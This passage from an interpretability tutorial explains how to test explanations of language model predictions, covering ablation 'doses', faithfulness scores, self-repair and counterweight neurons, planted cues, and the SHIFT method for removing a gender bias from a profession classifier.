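To check a claim such as "the quantity feature at CLS raised the NUM score", the analyst has to change the feature and leave the text alone, which word tests can't do. Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation copies its value from another text. Steering deliberately raises or lowers the activation, as in the attention experiments with "banana".

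These choices can give different answers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them all on one scale. Their language models judged whether statements were true, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

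A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes what distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Suppose the activations are 6 and 2 and the dataset average is 3:

| Change | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | −0.5 |
| Copy from the partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation pushes this neuron well past the value that signals the opposite answer instead of neutralising it, so the effect will look too large. Zero is a more natural choice for an autoencoder feature that is usually off. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender-related neurons, warns that both zero and mean ablation can produce internal states that never occurred in training. A resampled value is realistic on its own, but it may not fit the rest of the text, and the result depends on which text supplied it.

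Steering far outside the natural range is hard to interpret for the same reason. It shows what a feature can do, but not how much it contributed to the original prediction. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the effects on later neurons grew steadily with the dose between +1 and −1 but levelled off outside that range.

A reviewer should also ask whether the researchers measured the effects or only estimated them. Ablating thousands of features separately takes thousands of runs, so many papers estimate the effects from gradients. Marks and colleagues found that the simplest gradient estimate was accurate for most autoencoder features but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did better. Measuring the real effect of the top few features takes only a few runs and guards against such errors. Ablating random features as a control, which had no statistically significant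 effect in *GKnow*, also guards against them.

For a whole set of features, there are close counterparts of the two word tests. Let $m(C)$ be the average contrast when the model keeps only the features in $C$ and all others take their average values. Marks and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all})-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the set reproduces the full contrast, and 0 means that it does no better than averages. When the same formula is applied to everything outside the set, a value near 0 shows that the set missed nothing important.

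On the grammar task, fewer than 100 features and error terms reproduced most of Pythia-70M's performance. The diagram that the researchers interpreted in detail was smaller, with 86 units, and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Their interpretation may be right, but the diagram leaves out about four fifths of the behaviour. Removing just a few of the most important units destroyed the performance, so a feature set can be necessary for a prediction without fully explaining it.

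### When removing a true cause changes little

Ablation can also make an important feature look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to have a larger effect and partly compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads using resample ablation and found it imperfect and noisy.

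What looks like "repair" can occur without the model reacting to damage, if a later neuron was already offsetting part of the feature's effect before the feature was removed. Suppose a feature adds +2.0 to the class contrast directly, and a later neuron that reads the feature adds −1.5. Removing the feature also removes the neuron's −1.5, so the contrast falls by only 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way, and call such neurons counterweights. They describe a later unit's contribution to the answer as

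$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose given to an earlier neuron and $\gamma$ is fixed. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ opposes the earlier neuron's signal, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. In the example, "own" is 0 and $\gamma$ is −1.5. At a dose of 0 the neuron contributes nothing, and at −1 it contributes +1.5 in favour of the original answer.

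The researchers tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the true-or-false answer. Of 81 later units that those neurons could influence, 68 changed reliably with the dose. Among these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. One counterweight in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65–91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, depending on the model.

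Changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, although earlier work had suggested them as a partial cause. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on a name-completion task were also counterweights.

The evidence for standing counterweights is good, but the claim that they explain all self-repair is too strong. The researchers chose the 81 units because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the remaining 13 units didn't pass that test. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit the explanation either.

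Attention may also compensate in a different way. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads, but they needed fewer than half as many for the same effect once they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had ignored the word starts attending to it, taking over from the first head rather than counterbalancing it. They left the details for future work.

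When explaining one prediction, reporting the right numbers matters more than settling the disagreement over mechanism. A feature's direct contribution, the effect of removing it while the rest of the model responds, and the effect of removing it while later components keep their original values can all differ. In the example with the counterweight, they are 2.0, 0.5 and 2.0. A large gap between the second and third suggests compensation. A full split may show the cause as a large negative contribution from a later neuron. But some counterweights contribute almost nothing in the intact model because "own" and $\gamma$ cancel, so only an intervention can reveal them.

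### Models and texts with a known answer

All the tests so far compare an explanation with a model whose workings nobody fully knows. With a compiled model, such as one that Tracr produces from a hand-written program, the analyst knows in advance which variable each head copies and from where. A trained Transformer Program is nearly as good for testing explanations. In the "world" example, a correct attribution must credit the head that copied the word-category variable.

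Passing such a test is a minimum requirement. An ordinary BERT has overlapping features and probably many more partial backups than the test case, so a method that passes the test perfectly can still fail on BERT.

Developers can test explanations of an ordinary classifier by planting a cue that predicts the label in training, such as a rare word in every positive review, and checking whether the explanation finds it. This only works if the classifier learned to use the cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies training methods rather than explanations, shows why it might not. The paper uses Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders, and resamples the texts so that gender helps predict profession. Words about the profession were so informative that the researchers also had to flip 25% of the training labels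 to make the gender cue competitive.

Their test set completely reverses the link between gender and profession. Anyone testing an explanation could first reverse a cue in the same way. If accuracy falls sharply, the classifier relies on the cue and a good explanation should show it. If accuracy does not, an explanation that ignores the cue may be right. This check is useful because a classifier may not learn the rule that produced its labels, as happened with the transformers trained on artificial reviews with fixed word weights, which did not learn the additive rule.

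Another test is to add text that should not matter. Azarkhalili and colleagues put neutral sentences before and after film reviews and checked how many of each review's most important words still ranked among the most important. With 100 to 200 extra tokens on each side, PR-AG kept 71% of the top tenth, AttCAT 68%, SHAP 67% and raw attention 61%. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 92%. Some of the changes in ranking may be real, since the extra words compete for attention, so a correct explanation might score below 100%.

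### Using an explanation to repair a classifier

The most demanding test of an explanation is to act on it and check whether the predicted result follows. Marks and colleagues did this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a profession classifier on biographies from Bias in Bios in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could fit the training data equally well by using gender or profession.

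SHIFT first estimates which autoencoder features affect the classifier's output most. A person inspects these features and zeroes the ones they judge irrelevant to the task. They can then retrain the classifier's final weights on what remains, still without any texts that separate gender from profession.

The table shows accuracy on balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in both professions. In the gender column, 50% means that the predictions no longer follow gender. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

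| Method | Profession, % | Gender, % | Worst group, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

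SHIFT clearly outperformed concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method that classifies texts by their similarity to a list of concepts. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy for the worst group was 76.0% when people chose the features, compared with 62.9% when an automatic method with access to balanced data chose them. The labels must therefore have captured some of what the features do.

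The poor result for neurons is less convincing. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, including coordinates of a layer's output, and later work found that the neurons' own activations are much better units. The experiment covers only one pair of professions, and gender is an easy cue for a person to recognise. SHIFT shows that the labels were good enough to remove a bias on average, but not that the explanation of any single prediction was correct.

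Later experiments show that the result depends on the autoencoder. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a SHIFT-style test on four pairs of professions, in which the 20 features most related to gender were removed. Combining eight autoencoders by boosting, where each new one learns what the earlier ones missed, worked better than a single autoencoder on all four pairs. Pooling eight separately trained autoencoders worked worse. A likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features, so those left still supplied the gender cue.

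*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same biographies but finds the features more efficiently. It trains a sparse linear classifier on the autoencoder features and ranks them by the size of their weights. It then tests the classifier with and without retraining, using SHIFT as a baseline. A person still has to identify the gender features, and this step remains the bottleneck and the point where a misleading label would do the most harm.

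### Signs of failure

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The parts don't add up to the class contrast | A missing part or a mistake in the code |
| The error is as large as the top feature | The named features don't explain the prediction |
| The ranking is the same for every class | The method ignores the class weights |
| Deleting and masking give different rankings | The test partly measures the replacement |
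| The highlighted words look sensible, but removing them changes nothing | A plausible story, or other words that supply the same evidence |
| Zero and resample ablation disagree | At least one pushes the feature outside its usual range |
| Random features have as much effect as the named one | General damage to the model |
| A feature with a large direct contribution has little effect when removed | A counterweight or a backup; repeat with later components held fixed |
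| The explanation misses a planted cue | A bad explanation, or a classifier that never learned the cue |
| The bias survives after its features are removed | Duplicate features, wrong labels, or a cue hidden in the error |
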